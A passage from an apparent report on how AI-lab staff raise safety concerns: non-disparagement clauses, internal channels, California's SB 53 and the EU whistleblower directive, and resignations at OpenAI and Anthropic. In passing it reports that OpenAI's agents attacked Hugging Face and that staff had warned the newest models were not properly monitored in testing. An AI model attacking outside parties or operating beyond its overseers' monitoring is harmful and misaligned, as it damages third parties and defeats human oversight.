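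The channel covers only breaches of the policy, which has contained fewer firm promises since February 2026. An engineer who thinks a release is reckless, even though everyone followed the procedure, has to raise the concern some other way. The policy has no special route for complaints about the chief executive, and it doesn't specify which director receives a complaint about the RSO. These gaps matter because the company's board has included both Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Anonymity is also hard to preserve in small teams, since a report describing a test result that only three people saw must have come from one of them.

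### What people sign when they leave

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity so he could criticise the company in future. The New York Times valued that equity at about $1.7 million.

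Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested shares. The company released most former employees from the promise within days. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies for stronger protection against retaliation. In July, others complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to the authorities. Altman then announced that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity, according to an August 2024 report republished by CapEdge.

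This is one of the clearest cases of staff changing a developer's practice by speaking out. They could point to a specific document, and the company could fix the problem without delaying a product and had no respectable defence of the old terms. Staff who warn about a model usually have none of these advantages.

Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Its current policy rules out clauses that could discourage anyone from raising such concerns in public. It can still offer narrower clauses, but anyone who signs one must remain free to discuss safety and to reveal that the clause exists.

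In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that forbids retaliation and offers staff an anonymous hotline. In September 2026 it announced another internal process for safety issues. Neither releases anyone from confidentiality. A former employee may now call OpenAI reckless but generally can't publish the test results that led to that view. The dismissals of October 2026 were about confidentiality.

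### What the law protects

The table compares Anthropic's own channel with the protections in California's SB 53 and in the European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019.

| Protection | Who can use it | What the report must concern | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's staff | A possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The RSO, another executive or, for complaints about the RSO, a director |
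| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | A breach of EU law in the areas it covers, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or a public authority; the public in some circumstances |

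SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a head of preparedness and probably most of that person's team, but probably not an outside contractor or a product engineer who happens to find evidence of danger. California's older whistleblower law covers employees generally, but it mainly protects reports that somebody has broken the law, and a developer can build something very dangerous without breaking the law.

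Under SB 53, large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report.

SB 53 might protect some of what the three OpenAI researchers did. If Balesni reasonably believed that less readable models created a specific and substantial danger of the kind the law describes, his warnings to executives could qualify. His conversations with Greenblatt almost certainly wouldn't, because the law's list of recipients doesn't include independent researchers, auditors or journalists. In court, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI has refused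 to describe its evidence publicly, but it would find it much harder to withhold that evidence in such a case.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people and can protect someone who goes to the press. Usually they must first have reported to the authorities and waited three months, or in some cases six, without adequate action. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or expect retaliation or a cover-up from the authorities. But the directive depends on national laws and courts within the EU, so an engineer employed in San Francisco may find it hard to use. It also covers only reports of breaches of EU law, so a sincere belief that a model is too dangerous to release isn't enough.

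Legal protection doesn't make anyone act on a warning, either. The House Democrats' letter, which draws on The New York Times, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives dismissed the warning, replying that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

### Resignation as a form of influence

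An employee in that position can resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that a credible threat to leave makes an organisation listen to complaints, but that the people who care most about its quality may leave first. A safety lead can threaten to resign more than once, but resigning ends both that leverage and their access to internal documents.

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready for AGI. He also wanted more independence, because the constraints on what he could publish had become too great, though he thought some were reasonable. He later founded an institute that campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers. OpenAI accepted the idea of an external auditor in the White House accord nearly two years after he left, but by then its agents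 had attacked Hugging Face, so his departure can't have been much of the reason.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026. His resignation letter warned that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and within the organisation. He talked of studying poetry. He didn't accuse Anthropic of a particular failure or ask for a particular change, and a company can easily praise and then ignore a letter that makes no specific demand. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. Nothing suggests the two events were connected, but his departure evidently didn't prevent the change.

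Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, soon after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which made his sincerity hard to question. Lawmakers noticed, and within days Amodei and Altman both endorsed "pacing" AI development and promised embedded assessors. Anthropic later delayed training its next model.

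Of the three resignations, Coxon's is the most likely to have changed company practice, but whether it did is uncertain. He left when the public was already alarmed about the attack. Amodei had changed his mind over several months, so the resignation may have affected when he spoke more than what he believed. Coxon was also reacting to METR's report, which OpenAI staff had helped make possible. Korbak, who stayed and worked with the investigators, may have influenced the events of September as much as Coxon did by leaving.

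Threats to resign work best when nearly everyone makes them together. Altman quickly returned to OpenAI in November 2023 after 95% of its staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. This was the most effective protest by AI employees so far, and it protected the chief executive from directors who didn't trust him.

Safety staff have begun to organise on a smaller scale. Wang counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, on the July petition for the US government to slow the development of frontier AI. She guessed that this was 8 to 10% of the staff at frontier developers. Staff could sign without revealing secrets or leaving their jobs, and a company would find it far harder to dismiss a tenth of its staff than three people. But a petition that so many people can sign has to be general, so it can't be used to warn a board that a particular model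 failed a test last week.
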